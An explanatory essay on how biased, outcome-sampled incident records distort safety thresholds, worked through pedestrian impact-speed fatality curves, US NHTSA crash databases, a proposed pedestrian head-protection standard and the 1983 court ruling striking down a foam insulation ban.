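# Setting safety thresholds from unrepresentative incident data

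## How incident records become safety thresholds, and how they mislead

A safety threshold is a number at which a legal duty, a test or a protective measure applies, such as a street's speed limit or the speed at which a new car must protect its occupants in a crash test. Regulators often base these numbers on incident data, which are records of harmful or nearly harmful events compiled by police, hospitals, investigators, companies, journalists or members of the public. These records seldom represent the events fairly, because they tend to include too many of the worst cases and miss many of the others. Sometimes nobody outside the organisation that made the records can check them. Most experience with these problems comes from vehicles and consumer products, but they have recently arisen for advanced AI models too.

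An official setting a safety threshold has to derive a single figure from a file of incidents. An official setting a speed limit, for example, cannot use a range, because a road sign shows one speed.

### From incidents to a number

Incident records usually become a safety threshold in four steps. An official or, more often, a team of researchers collects cases and uses them to estimate a risk curve, which gives the probability of death or injury at each level of exposure, such as each impact speed. Someone then chooses how much risk to tolerate and sets the threshold at the exposure where the curve reaches that risk.

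Pedestrian crash records have been used in this way to support speed limits. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled 15 studies of pedestrian deaths, covering 36,138 people struck by the front of a motor vehicle. One Japanese study supplied 32,614 of those people, but leaving it out barely changed the result. The risk curves come from logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped line to yes-or-no outcomes such as death and survival. On the pooled curve, a pedestrian's risk of death reaches 5% at an impact speed of 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h, 50% at 59 km/h and 90% at 80 km/h. Hussain and colleagues concluded that these results support speed limits of 30 to 40 km/h where many people walk.

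That conclusion depends partly on a value judgement that a 5% or 10% chance of death is tolerable, which cannot be derived from the 15 studies. An official who uses the curve to set a speed limit is also making an assumption about how drivers behave. The speed at impact can differ from the posted limit because some drivers exceed the limit and others brake before they hit anyone.

The choice of curve matters a good deal too. Three researchers at the automated-driving company Waymo, Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor, in *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*, needed a risk curve for American city streets. (An ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive.) They took one that other researchers had derived from German crash investigations and averaged it over the ages of American pedestrians.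 With *v* as the impact speed in km/h, it puts the probability of death at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(7.000 − 0.087*v*)).

The German curve reaches a 10% risk at about 55 km/h, while the pooled curve reaches it at 37 km/h. Two officials with the same tolerance for risk could therefore set thresholds about 18 km/h apart, depending on which crashes were in their data. The gap does not prove either curve wrong, since the German one covers people aged 15 and over in collisions with passenger vehicles, while the pooled one also includes children and other vehicles and draws on six countries.

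### How a file can mislead

Deaths produce many police and medical records, while a bruised knee may produce none. Researchers who work from these records can easily end up collecting cases at a rate that depends on how severe the outcome was, which is called outcome-based sampling.

Suppose, for illustration, that cars strike 1,000 pedestrians at a given speed and 100 of them die, a risk of 10%. A file that includes every death but only one survivor in ten contains 100 deaths and 90 survivors, so deaths make up 53% of its cases. Weighting corrects this by counting each case in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the file. Each death counts once because every death was included, and each survivor counts ten times because only one in ten was. The weighted total is 100 deaths among 1,000 people, which gives the original risk of 10%.

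Without the correction, the error carries over into the threshold. Suppose that at some lower speed only 11 of every 1,000 pedestrians die. Collected the same way, the file for that speed would show deaths in about 10% of cases. An official who tolerates a 10% risk and uses the uncorrected file would choose that speed, where the true risk is about 1%. The correction also depends on knowing that one survivor in ten entered the file. If the official wrongly believes it was one in five, the corrected risk at the original speed comes out at 18% instead of 10%.

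Complaint files are also unrepresentative. People call a safety hotline about an air bag that burned them, but rarely about one that worked. Whether a failure gets reported depends on how noticeable it is, whether the owner blames the product, and perhaps whether newspapers have covered it. Slow or invisible harms may produce hardly any calls.

Even a complete list of incidents is hard to interpret without a denominator, the number of uses, miles, crashes or test runs among which the incidents occurred. Forty burns is a terrible record for a heater that sold a thousand units but a fairly good one for a heater that sold ten million. Campolettano and colleagues had a denominator because their data came from a fleet whose dashboard cameras and sensors ran whether or not anything went wrong. They found 42 collisions with pedestrians in about 66 million miles of driving on local streets in Los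 Angeles, or roughly one per 1.6 million miles. Miles are the right denominator for how often collisions happen, but the right one for the risk of death at a given speed is the number of people struck at that speed. A set of incident records can easily include one of these denominators without the other.

The reporting rate, the share of incidents that reach the record, can also distort risk estimates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes vehicle safety standards, has tried to measure this rate for road crashes through telephone surveys of households. A survey completed in 2010 collected data on 2,299 crashes, of which 697 had not been reported to the police. After weighting, NHTSA estimated that about 30% of crashes went unreported, down from 47% in a similar survey in 1981. Most of the unreported crashes involved only property damage, so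 police reports can overstate the share of crashes that cause injuries. If 100 crashes include 10 with injuries, and 30 without injuries go unreported, injuries occur in 10% of all crashes but 14% of those in police reports. NHTSA tries to include the missing crashes when it estimates costs. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), published for the agency, includes both reported and unreported crashes in its totals, such as its figure of 4.5 million people injured.

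Measurement error can distort a file even when it contains all the right cases. Investigators have traditionally estimated how much a vehicle's speed changed in a crash from the damage. Many cars now carry an event data recorder, which logs that change directly. Niehoff and Gabler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Winsmash Delta-V Estimates*, compared the two for 121 crashes in a federal file and found that the estimates from damage were 23% too low on average. With that error, a true change of 52 km/h would enter the file as 40 km/h, and the resulting injury curve would make speed changes of around 40 km/h look more dangerous than they are. In a separate paper on these recorders, Gabler also noted that about half of the speed changes in the same federal file for 2000 were unknown.

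These errors directly affect safety rules. In *Comparison of Measured Velocity Change in Frontal Crash Tests*, Stucki and Fessahaie (1998) derived a correction for the federal file and warned that changing its speeds substantially would alter estimates of the lives and injuries at stake in any new test speed under Standard 208, the American rule on protecting occupants in frontal crashes. Making the same error on both sides of a comparison is a partial defence. In *How the 64.4km/h (40mi/h) Frontal Offset Deformable Barrier Crash Test*, Aylor, Nolan and colleagues compared the severity of a 64.4 km/h laboratory test with that of real crashes by running the same reconstruction program on the test cars that investigators had used for the real crashes.

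Sometimes the records are accurate but describe the wrong population. According to Campolettano and colleagues, the most complete American dataset on pedestrian crashes with proper injury data covers 549 crashes in six areas between 1994 and 1998. Car shapes and medical care have changed since then, so they had to choose between old American crashes and German ones, and they used the risk curve from the German data. Either way, the official has to assume that the risk measured in one population applies to another, and can't test that assumption with the dataset alone.

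The last problem is that outsiders cannot check some records. A federal order requires car makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes, so the companies under scrutiny write the reports. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the department had missed a chance to deal with under-reporting.

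Whether data are representative is a separate question from whether they are verifiable. A sample is representative if its make-up matches the population the threshold is meant for, or can be weighted to match it. Data are verifiable if someone other than the body that made the records can inspect them. A public list of every fatal crash, with the police reports attached, would be easy to check but would still give a very poor picture of crashes in general. A manufacturer that logs every journey of every car it has sold may have a perfectly representative record, but if it gives the regulator only a page of totals, the regulator has to take them on trust, and weighting cannot fix that.

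### The main crash files in the United States

American crash data come in several files, and the same agency runs all those described here. The files differ in how crashes enter them, which largely determines how officials can use them.

The Fatality Analysis Reporting System is a census of fatal crashes in the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. It includes crashes that involve a motor vehicle on a road open to the public and result in a death within 30 days. NHTSA runs consistency checks that reject impossible entries, such as a crash recorded as happening at 11 a.m. and at dusk, but plausible mistakes presumably get through. The census is a sound basis for counting deaths and tracking them over time. It cannot produce a risk curve on its own because it leaves out every crash that everyone survived.

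The Crash Report Sampling System covers crashes of all severities. According to NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User’s Manual, 2016-2024* (2026), police report more than six million crashes a year, and the agency samples about 50,000 of the reports. It deliberately oversamples serious crashes. Crashes that kill or injure a pedestrian make up an estimated 2.3% of police-reported crashes but 9% of the target sample, while crashes outside all the priority groups make up 42.4% of police-reported crashes but only 20% of the sample. Cases are selected by outcome, as in the invented file of 190 cases, but NHTSA designed the selection and so knows each crash's chance of being included. It publishes a weight for each crash and warns that an analyst who treats the file as a simple random sample risks "severe bias".

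With the weights, this file can be used to estimate how many crashes of each kind occur nationally. It is much less informative about how they happened, because the coders see only the police report. In 2024, the entry on whether police had reported a person's drinking was unknown or missing for 48.3% of people. NHTSA fills such gaps with statistical estimates, which it keeps separate from the original entries. The system excludes crashes that were never reported to the police.

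Better evidence on injuries comes from a smaller sample, the Crash Investigation Sampling System. NHTSA's *Crash Investigation Sampling System* describes how technicians visit the scene, measure the damaged vehicles, interview victims and read medical records. Outside researchers can get the files without names or exact locations, so they can redo the calculations but cannot reinvestigate the crashes. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) reports that in 2024, 5,290 investigated crashes represented an estimated 2.88 million, an average of more than 500 each. These files give officials their best chance of estimating how injury rises with crash severity, at least for people inside cars.

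NHTSA began sampling pedestrian and cyclist crashes only in 2024. That year's sample had 383 crashes, including those involving other people outside motor vehicles. From these, NHTSA estimated that 3,627 people outside motor vehicles had injuries of the highest severity, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance in sampling may have shifted the estimate) of 2,213. A curve for pedestrian deaths would need far more cases, and the agency has since been adding sites.

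Finally, NHTSA picks a small number of crashes by hand. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* explains that teams study just over 100 crashes a year in great depth, choosing them to suit the agency's current needs from tips by manufacturers, police, insurers, doctors, vehicle owners and its own hotline. NHTSA calls the result "an anecdotal data set". These cases can show how a particular air bag or child seat hurt someone, even while a technology is still too new to turn up often in a random sample, but they cannot show how common the injury is. They have still been used in rulemaking, and NHTSA says that its census of early air bag crashes played "a pivotal role" in establishing Standard 208. FreightWaves' *OIG report flags ongoing safety challenges for DOT in highway safety* reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general had found the programme's procedures inadequate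 in a July 2025 audit, and that three recommendations were still open.

### Four views of what to do

An official who has to set a threshold will often have data more like the hand-picked cases than the weighted samples. There are broadly four views on what the official should do in that situation.

- The sample can be corrected: if officials know, or can estimate, how cases came to enter the file, they can weight them to match the population and take the threshold from the corrected curve.
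- The rule must wait: until the data are representative and outsiders can check them, the regulator has no basis for a binding number.
- The regulator should set a provisional limit, a binding number that it adopts under stated uncertainty, with a date or a programme of data collection for reviewing it.
- The number should come from something other than incidents, such as laboratory tests, existing good practice or what manufacturers can feasibly achieve.

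## The view that the sample can be corrected: pedestrian deaths and impact speed

People who favor correcting a biased sample point out that the bias can often be measured. Crash investigators can compare the share of deaths in their sample with the share in national statistics and weight the cases to match. The regulator then gets a usable risk curve from existing investigations. This is a big advantage when a representative sample would take years to collect and people would go on dying in the meantime.

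Research on pedestrian deaths is probably the best evidence that an unrepresentative sample can be corrected. For decades, researchers estimated the risk of death at different impact speeds from uncorrected data. When others began to weight the data, the estimated risk at 60 km/h fell from at least 80% to about 20%.

### The old estimates and the new ones

Hussain and colleagues, whose pooled curve appeared in the previous section, report that early studies estimated an 80 to 90% risk of death at an impact speed of 60 km/h. Some of the early data came from Britain, where Ashton, Mackay and colleagues investigated crashes in the 1960s and 1970s. Ashton's 1980 study covered 358 pedestrians of all ages and, as was normal at the time, used no weights. In *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*, Rosén, Stigson and Sander (2011) found that every paper written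 before 2000 had directly analysed data with a large bias towards severe and fatal injuries, and so had overestimated the risk of death.

Two of those reviewers had already produced a corrected curve. Rosén and Sander, in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, describe how they built it from the German In-Depth Accident Study, whose teams investigate crashes at the scene around Hanover and Dresden. They took 490 pedestrians aged 15 or over whom the front of a passenger car had hit between 1999 and 2007. Of these, 36 died. They then weighted the cases to match national statistics and fitted a logistic curve, with *v* in km/h as before:

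p = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090*v*)).

The estimated risk of death is about 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 km/h and 18% at 60 km/h. Earlier estimates for 50 km/h, from studies in the 1990s, ranged from 40% to 90%.

The fall might have had little to do with weighting, because cars and hospitals improved between the British crashes and the German ones. The best evidence against that explanation comes from Davis, who in 2001 reweighted the old British crashes by age group and injury severity. *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2011) compares Davis's results with later ones. In the reweighted British data, the risk of death reaches 25% only at 38 mph (61 km/h), which is close to the modern German estimate even though the cars and medical care were the same as in the original British data.

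### How the correction works

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of death rise in a straight line with speed. The odds are the number of deaths per survivor, so if *p* is the true probability of death at speed *v*,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b*v*.

Suppose that each death is *r* times as likely as each survivor to enter the file. At every speed, the file then contains *r* times as many deaths per survivor as there really were. Multiplying the odds by *r* adds ln *r* to the log-odds, so the file gives

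ln(odds in the file) = (a + ln r) + b*v*.

The slope *b* is unchanged, and only the intercept moves. On a graph the whole curve keeps its shape and slides to the left. To find how far, take any level of risk *q*. It really occurs at the speed

*v* = (ln(q / (1 − q)) − a) / b,

but in the file *a* has become a + ln *r*, so the same risk appears at a speed that is lower by (ln r)/b. If *r* is 10, as in the invented file of 190 cases, and *b* is 0.1 per km/h, the error is 2.3/0.1, or 23 km/h. An official looking for a speed that really is 50 km/h would settle on 27 km/h.

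Researchers can undo this by subtracting ln *r* from the intercept or by weighting each case. They don't need to know *r* very precisely, because the error depends on its logarithm. If the true ratio is 10 and the researcher believes it is 5, the remaining error is (ln 2)/0.1, or 7 km/h, which is much smaller than the 23 km/h error without any correction.

Some comparisons need no correction. Because *b* stays the same, the file gives the right ratio between the odds of death at two speeds. With the German slope, going from 30 to 50 km/h multiplies the odds by about six, and an unweighted file should give roughly the same ratio.

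The formula also shows how heavily the early files would have had to overrepresent deaths. Turning a true risk of 20% into an apparent risk of 80 or 90% means raising the odds from 0.25 to between 4 and 9, so each death would need to be 16 to 36 times as likely as each survivor to enter the file. That ratio is large, and other differences between the studies may have contributed, although Davis's result suggests that the missing weights mattered most.

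The correction works only if selection depends on the outcome alone. Among people who died, those hit at high speed must have been as likely to enter the file as those hit at low speed, and the same must hold among survivors. This condition can easily fail. If investigators mostly hear about survivors who went to hospital, and fast impacts put more people in hospital, the file will miss many survivors of slow impacts but few survivors of fast ones. The ratio *r* will then change with speed, so the slope will be wrong too, and subtracting a single number won't correct it.

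Tefft's study is an example of this in real data. He used the Pedestrian Crash Data Study, the file of 549 American crashes from the 1990s mentioned earlier. NHTSA had not designed it to be representative, and it came without weights. Tefft kept 422 pedestrians aged 15 or over, of whom 66 had died, and compared them with the national figures for the same years. Deaths made up 15.6% of his sample but 8.3% of struck pedestrians nationally. Incapacitating injuries were also over-represented, at 33.2% against 25.0%. For each of three injury groups, he divided the national number by the number in the sample, so each death represented about 108 people, each incapacitating injury about 153 and each milder case about 265.

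If we treat all survivors as one group, a death was about twice as likely as a survivor to enter this file. With Tefft's slope, the formula predicts that the uncorrected curve is about 5 mph too far to the left at every level of risk. The actual error was 4 mph at a 10% risk of death and only 2 mph at a 90% risk. This is probably because most people who survived a very fast impact had incapacitating injuries, which the file also over-represented, so the ratio of deaths to survivors was less distorted at high speeds. Weighting the three groups separately corrects for this, as long as speed did not affect selection within each group.

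It is hard to check whether that holds. Hussain and colleagues point out that national statistics do not record impact speeds, so the deaths in a sample may have happened at quite different speeds from deaths in general. This seems a fair objection to weighting, and a comparison by Rosén and Sander only partly answers it. The median impact speed in their fatal crashes was 57 km/h, and the medians in an Australian and a British dataset were both between 50 and 60 km/h. They made the comparison to check for systematic errors in the speed estimates, but it also makes it less likely that the German teams had sampled an unusual set of deaths.

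Hussain and colleagues' second reason for doubting that weighting matters is much weaker. They found that the odds of death rise by about 11% per km/h across all their studies and by about 9% in the weighted ones, and concluded that weighting does not change the results markedly. But these figures describe the slope, which outcome-based sampling does not affect. If the derivation is right, weighted and unweighted studies should have similar slopes but different intercepts. Eleven of the 15 studies behind the pooled curve for deaths used no weights, so that curve may well put each level of risk at too low a speed. If so, the risks that Hussain and colleagues cite in support of low speed limits are too high.

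### What happens to the case for lower speeds

Some arguments about speed fail once the sample is corrected. On the German curve, a system that brakes a car from 80 to 60 km/h just before it hits someone cuts the risk of death from 57% to 18%. Rosén and Sander note that the old results made impacts above 60 km/h look practically unsurvivable, which would mean that such braking achieves very little.

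The general case for slower traffic holds up better. Rosén and Sander stress that the risk of death is about five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h, and they still want speeds to be as low as possible wherever cars might hit pedestrians. The correction also doesn't change the number of deaths, which countries count directly. If each impact is less deadly than researchers used to think, there must be more impacts than the old curves implied. A measure that halves the risk per impact would therefore still prevent half of those deaths.

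The correction most weakens arguments that set the speed limit where the risk of death reaches some round number. On the German curve, the risk reaches 10% at 52 km/h. An official who tolerates a 10% risk of death could use that curve to defend a limit of 50 km/h on a street full of pedestrians. To defend 30 km/h, the official would have to tolerate far less risk or count something other than deaths.

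Many road safety experts now base safe speeds on the risk of serious injury. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety describe a common definition of a safe impact speed as the speed at which a pedestrian has a 10% chance of serious injury. Serious injury means level 3 or above on the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale, or death. In the recent American crashes they studied, pedestrians reached that risk at 24 km/h (15 mph), and they suggest a 15 mph limit in areas with many pedestrians. A low limit can therefore still be justified after the sample is corrected, but only because the definition of unacceptable harm has changed.

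### Why corrected curves still differ

Weighted analyses have produced different curves. The table gives the impact speeds at which the risk of death reaches 10% and 50% in five of them. The figures for Davis and for Richards, who studied newer British crashes, come from Tefft's comparison.

| Study | Crashes | 10% risk of death | 50% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Britain, 1966–1979 | 53 km/h | 69 km/h |
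| Rosén and Sander | Germany, 1999–2007 | 52 km/h | 77 km/h |
| Richards | Britain, 2000–2009 | 53 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Tefft | United States, 1994–1998 | 37 km/h | 68 km/h |
| Monfort and Mueller | United States, 2015–2022 | 50 km/h | 68 km/h |

Tefft's curve reaches each level of risk at a notably low speed: a 10% risk of death at 23 mph (37 km/h), 25% at 32 mph (51 km/h) and 50% at 42 mph (68 km/h). More recent German work, cited by Monfort and Mueller, puts the 10% point at 56 km/h (35 mph). These two corrected estimates differ by 19 km/h, nearly as much as the 23 km/h error in the worked example, so the source of the difference matters a lot.

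Most of the gap between the two studies seems to come from differences in who was hit, and by what. Tefft's headline figures are averages for all American pedestrians aged 15 or over, including elderly people and those hit by pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs). A 70-year-old faces about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit 10 mph faster. When Tefft recalculated the risk for a 45-year-old hit by a car, the speed carrying a 10% risk of death rose from 23 to 30 mph. The matching figure from Rosén and Sander's data is 33 mph. This adjustment therefore removes about seven of the ten mph between the studies.

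Monfort and Mueller combined 202 crashes, most of them in Michigan and the rest in California, New Jersey and Texas, and weighted them to match the national distribution of injuries. They also measured the height of each vehicle's hood at its front edge. The median pickup in their sample was 33 cm taller at that point than the median car, and in an otherwise average crash this difference raised the risk of serious injury from 29% to 60%. The estimated risk of death rose from 2.7% to 12%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Their curve for a car of median height was close to the German one, and they suggest that the size of American vehicles might largely explain the difference between the countries.

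Height mattered much less in slow impacts. A pedestrian's risk of serious injury reached 10% at 25 km/h when hit by a car of median height and at 23 km/h when hit by a pickup of median height. An official could therefore use either curve to set a low speed limit, but the curves are not interchangeable for deciding how a hood should perform at higher speeds.

The age of the data is harder to interpret. Monfort and Mueller compared their results with Tefft's journal version, *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), which moved his 10% point slightly, to 24.1 mph. In the newer crashes, the risk reached 10% only at 31.3 mph, and the two curves came together at higher speeds. They had not expected this. SUVs grew from 30% to 57% of registered passenger vehicles in the United States between 2010 and 2023, so one would expect crashes from the 1990s to understate the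 danger today. Monfort and Mueller suggest that Tefft's file contained more pickups and cargo vans than theirs, and better medical care may also have helped.

Weighting does not correct errors in the recorded speeds. German investigators mostly estimate impact speed from how far the car travelled while braking after it hit the pedestrian. With deceleration *d* and braking distance *s*, the speed is √(2*ds*). If both inputs are typically off by 10%, the speed will be off by about 7%. Rosén and Sander thought the typical error across all their cases was probably around 15%. Random errors flatten the curve, because investigators record some fast, fatal impacts as slower than they were and some slow, survivable ones as faster.

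Rosén and Sander tested how much errors in the recorded speeds mattered by adding random errors of increasing size. They refitted the curve 50 times at each size, tracked how the slope and intercept changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the curve without any errors. It barely differed from the original up to 50 km/h, but at higher speeds the true risk was probably somewhat higher. Tefft found a similar pattern. When he used only the most accurate speeds, the speed at which the risk of death reaches 10% moved by just 1 mph, but the speed for a 90% risk fell from 58 to 55 mph. These results are reassuring for speed limits in towns, though Rosén and Sander admit that they based their assumptions about the size of the errors mainly on experience and common sense. A systematic error would be worse than a random one because it would shift the whole curve.

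Unreported minor crashes affect the low-speed end of the curve. Tefft weighted his sample to match the crashes that police recorded, which probably leave out many people who were barely hurt. To test the effect of this omission, he supposed that the true number of people with minor injuries or none was 50% higher than in the national data, and the number with incapacitating injuries 10% higher. The speed for a 10% risk of death rose from 23 to 26 mph, while the speed for a 90% risk stayed at 58 mph. If the data missed more people than he supposed, the speeds at the low end would rise further.

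Finally, the samples contain very few deaths at low speeds. Only seven of the 66 deaths in Tefft's sample happened below 20 mph, and the German curve is based on 36 deaths at all speeds. The low end of each curve, which officials need for setting speed limits, therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the log-odds of death rise linearly with speed. This may be partly why the five studies agree better about where the risk reaches 50% than about where it reaches 10%.

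Correction still looks clearly worthwhile here because it removes an error that had multiplied the estimated risk by four or more. Much of the remaining disagreement has identifiable causes, and an official can reduce it further by choosing a curve based on pedestrians and vehicles like those on local streets. But these studies cannot establish whether the risk of death reaches 10% at 45 or 50 km/h, and a threshold that depends on that difference would need better data.

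### The American proposal on pedestrian head protection

The same two crash files appear in a recent proposal for a test speed. In September 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* proposed a new Standard 228, which would require the hoods of cars, SUVs, pickups and other light vehicles to cushion a pedestrian's head in impacts at up to 40 km/h (25 mph). Testers would launch two artificial heads at the hood, one with the mass of a six-year-old's head and one with that of an average man's. The speeds and angles would match those of a pedestrian's head hitting the hood when a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h strikes the person from the side.

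Sensors in each headform measure its acceleration, which testers use to calculate a score called the head injury criterion. The score would have to stay below 1,000 over an area equal to at least two-thirds of the hood, and below 1,700 over the rest of the test area, where hard parts under the hood are difficult to avoid. NHTSA associates a score of 1,000 with an 11% risk of severe brain injury and a score of 1,700 with a 36% risk. It estimated that the standard would prevent about 67 deaths a year at a cost of roughly $3 to $4 per vehicle.

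NHTSA took most of the test procedure from Global Technical Regulation No. 9, a 2008 international rule that it helped write. In its proposal, the agency defends the 40 km/h test speed by saying that about 70% of pedestrian injuries from vehicle impacts happen at or below that speed. It cites Rosén and Sander's original German study and an analysis of selected cases from the Pedestrian Crash Data Study for a similar figure, roughly two-thirds.

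Speed-limit arguments use risk curves, which give the chance of death at a given speed, whereas NHTSA wanted to know what share of injured people were hit below a given speed. Sampling by outcome distorts that share too. A dataset with too many deaths has too many fast impacts, so it will understate the share of injuries that a 40 km/h test covers. Weighting can correct this in the same way, but it cannot determine what share is enough.

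At one point the proposal applies the two-thirds figure to deaths as well as injuries, but this does not fit the crash files. The median impact speed in fatal crashes was 57 km/h in the German data and 35 mph (56 km/h) in Tefft's American sample, where 43 of the 66 deaths happened at 30 mph or more. A 40 km/h test therefore seems to cover most injuries but only a minority of deaths. As a partial answer, NHTSA expects softer hoods to help at higher speeds too, and automatic emergency braking to slow more impacts to 40 km/h or less. It made this braking compulsory for new light vehicles in a rule published in May 2024.

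Car makers' objections to pedestrian standards have mostly concerned other things. In 1981 NHTSA proposed limiting the force a bumper could exert on a pedestrian's leg in a 20 mph crash, but later dropped the proposal because softer bumpers proved impracticable. When it presented plans for a head protection rule in 1991, every manufacturer that responded said the tests would require at least some major redesign. NHTSA dropped those plans too, for reasons that included cost and uncertain benefits. In July 2022 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, wrote to support a reading of the international rule that matched a proposed amendment. NHTSA had declined to back the amendment because it could reduce the area of hood that testers may strike.

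Outside the industry, Consumer Reports urged NHTSA to adopt the standard. Monfort and Mueller made a more basic criticism of similar tests that NHTSA planned to add to its consumer rating programme. Firing a headform at a hood can encourage manufacturers to make the hood softer, but it gives them no direct reason to make it lower, and Monfort and Mueller's results suggest that hood height matters a great deal.

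NHTSA adopted the tests for its rating programme in November 2024. That same month, it extended the comment period for the proposed binding standard. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024), an online record of the rulemaking, listed no final rule, only the original proposal and a second notice from November 2024.

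## The view that a rule must wait for representative and open data: consumer product cases

Tefft could correct his sample of pedestrian crashes because he had national statistics on the true number of people in each injury group. Regulators of household products rarely have comparable figures for weighting their cases. Nobody counts the families who live with a certain type of insulation or window blind and come to no harm. Manufacturers, and sometimes judges, have argued that a regulator in this position should wait for representative data that outsiders can check before issuing a binding rule.

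There is a good case for waiting. A binding rule applies to everyone who makes or buys the product, so a rule based on the worst cases may take something useful off the market to prevent a harm that hardly ever happens, or that a cheaper remedy would have dealt with. An agency also has little reason to pay for a random sample if courts accept a file of complaints as the basis for a rule. And when the agency keeps its records private, the people who have to obey the rule can't point out its mistakes.

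Much of the argument has concerned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the American agency that sets safety standards for household goods. Federal appeals courts have struck down at least three of its rules because the data behind them were weak: a ban on foam insulation in 1983, a limit on small magnets in 2016 and a standard for window cords in 2023.

### The ban on foam insulation

Urea-formaldehyde foam is insulation that installers pump into the walls of a house. As it sets and for several years afterward, it gives off declining amounts of formaldehyde, a gas that can irritate the eyes and airways. In 1976 a consumer office in Denver asked CPSC to set a standard for such insulation. In 1982 the agency went further and banned the foam from homes and schools, on the grounds that it caused irritation and posed a risk of cancer. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck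 down the ban a year later. The opinion by its chief judge, *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Clark, 1983), is largely about sampling.

CPSC had estimated the cancer risk in three steps. It gathered formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 insulated homes and calculated that the level averaged 0.08 parts per million (ppm) over the nine years after installation, compared with 0.03 ppm in 103 homes without the foam. To estimate the gas's effect, it used an experiment in which 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 ppm for six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 had nasal cancer. It then used a computer model, Global 79, to extrapolate from the rats to people breathing less than a hundredth as much. The model predicted that living in an insulated home for nine years, 16 hours a day, would cause between 0 and 51 extra cancers per million people.

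The court objected mainly to the first step. The occupants of 827 of the 1,164 homes (71%) had complained about the foam. CPSC meant the model to estimate the risk in an average insulated home, but it had neither explained why it relied on complaint homes nor tested a random sample.

The agency pointed out that laboratory tests on nine wall panels had given similar results. The panels had spent nine to twelve months under black plastic in an open carport. They averaged 0.13 ppm, but seven of them averaged only 0.07 ppm, so the other two must have averaged about 0.34 ppm. Clark did not think one flawed dataset could validate another, which seems right because both were likely to err in the same direction.

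Clark also criticised CPSC for relying on a single experiment. With so few animals, he wrote, 20 more or 20 fewer cancers would have altered the predicted risk drastically. This criticism is less convincing, because if the prediction were simply proportional to the number of cancers, a difference of 20 would change it by about a fifth. The larger uncertainty lay in extrapolating to much lower doses, since rats that breathed 5.6 or 2.0 ppm had not developed a statistically significant number of cancers. Clark wrote that "to make precise estimates, precise data are required," and he left most of the industry's objections to the model undecided because he considered the data too poor to put into it.

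The evidence on irritation lacked a denominator. CPSC had investigated 350 homes where people reported coughs, headaches and other symptoms. The symptoms usually began right after installation and often eased when people left the house. Clark accepted that the complaints pointed to a real problem, but they could not show how likely it was. A scientific committee had estimated that somewhat less than 20% of people might react at 0.25 ppm, about three times the average level in the insulated homes. CPSC's lawyer had conceded that the ban needed both findings, and the court would have rejected either one.

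Complaints can also lead regulators to the wrong remedy. Clark noted that most of the health problems the foam did cause seemed to come from faulty installation, such as badly mixed chemicals or foam in attics and interior walls. The industry had proposed a product standard to prevent this. If a minority of installations caused most of the harm, a standard might have removed it without a ban.

### What a random sample changed

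Figures from a Canadian government study, which Clark gives in a footnote, allow a rough estimate of how much complaint homes can overstate the foam's effect. Formaldehyde averaged 0.054 ppm in 1,146 foam-insulated homes that were the subject of inquiries, 0.040 ppm in 651 foam-insulated homes chosen at random, and 0.034 ppm in 378 homes without the foam. The foam therefore appears to have added 0.020 ppm in the first group but only 0.006 ppm, less than a third as much, in the random sample.

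Suppose that the American complaint homes were like the Canadian homes with inquiries and that CPSC's other 337 homes were like the random ones. The average increase in CPSC's file would then be

0.71 × 0.020 + 0.29 × 0.006 ≈ 0.016 ppm,

or about 2.7 times the increase in a typical insulated home. Global 79 assumed that risk is proportional to dose at low levels. On that assumption, removing the bias would cut the upper limit from 51 cancers per million to about 19.

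CPSC objected that the Canadian researchers had ignored the age of the insulation. The objection is serious because foam gives off the most gas in its first months. If the random homes had mostly old foam, the 0.006 ppm would understate what a new installation adds. Age could also explain part of the gap between the two insulated groups, since people may be more likely to inquire soon after installation, when the smell and symptoms are worst. The court agreed that age mattered and declined to conclude that insulated and uninsulated homes were essentially the same.

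CPSC might have been able to correct for its unrepresentative sample. It had measurements from 337 homes without complaints, so it could have reported homes with and without complaints separately. With an estimate of the share of insulated homes that had complaints, it could also have weighted the two groups. This would have worked only if the 337 were typical of homes without complaints, but even a rough correction would have answered part of the court's objection.

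### The case against the ruling

In a petition for rehearing, CPSC argued that the rat study had exceeded official guidelines for identifying human carcinogens and that a New York University animal study closely corroborated it. The agency also defended its measurements in homes and said the court was wrong to require precise estimates of cancer risk. Canada had also banned the foam, though its own survey found only a small average increase.

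The ban stayed in force until Solicitor General Rex Lee, who decides which cases the federal government takes to the Supreme Court, chose not to appeal. According to CPSC, he wrote that his choice "does not reflect any disagreement with the merit of the commission's decision". His letter is weak evidence that the court was wrong about the data, but it suggests that officials outside the agency still thought the ban was sensible.

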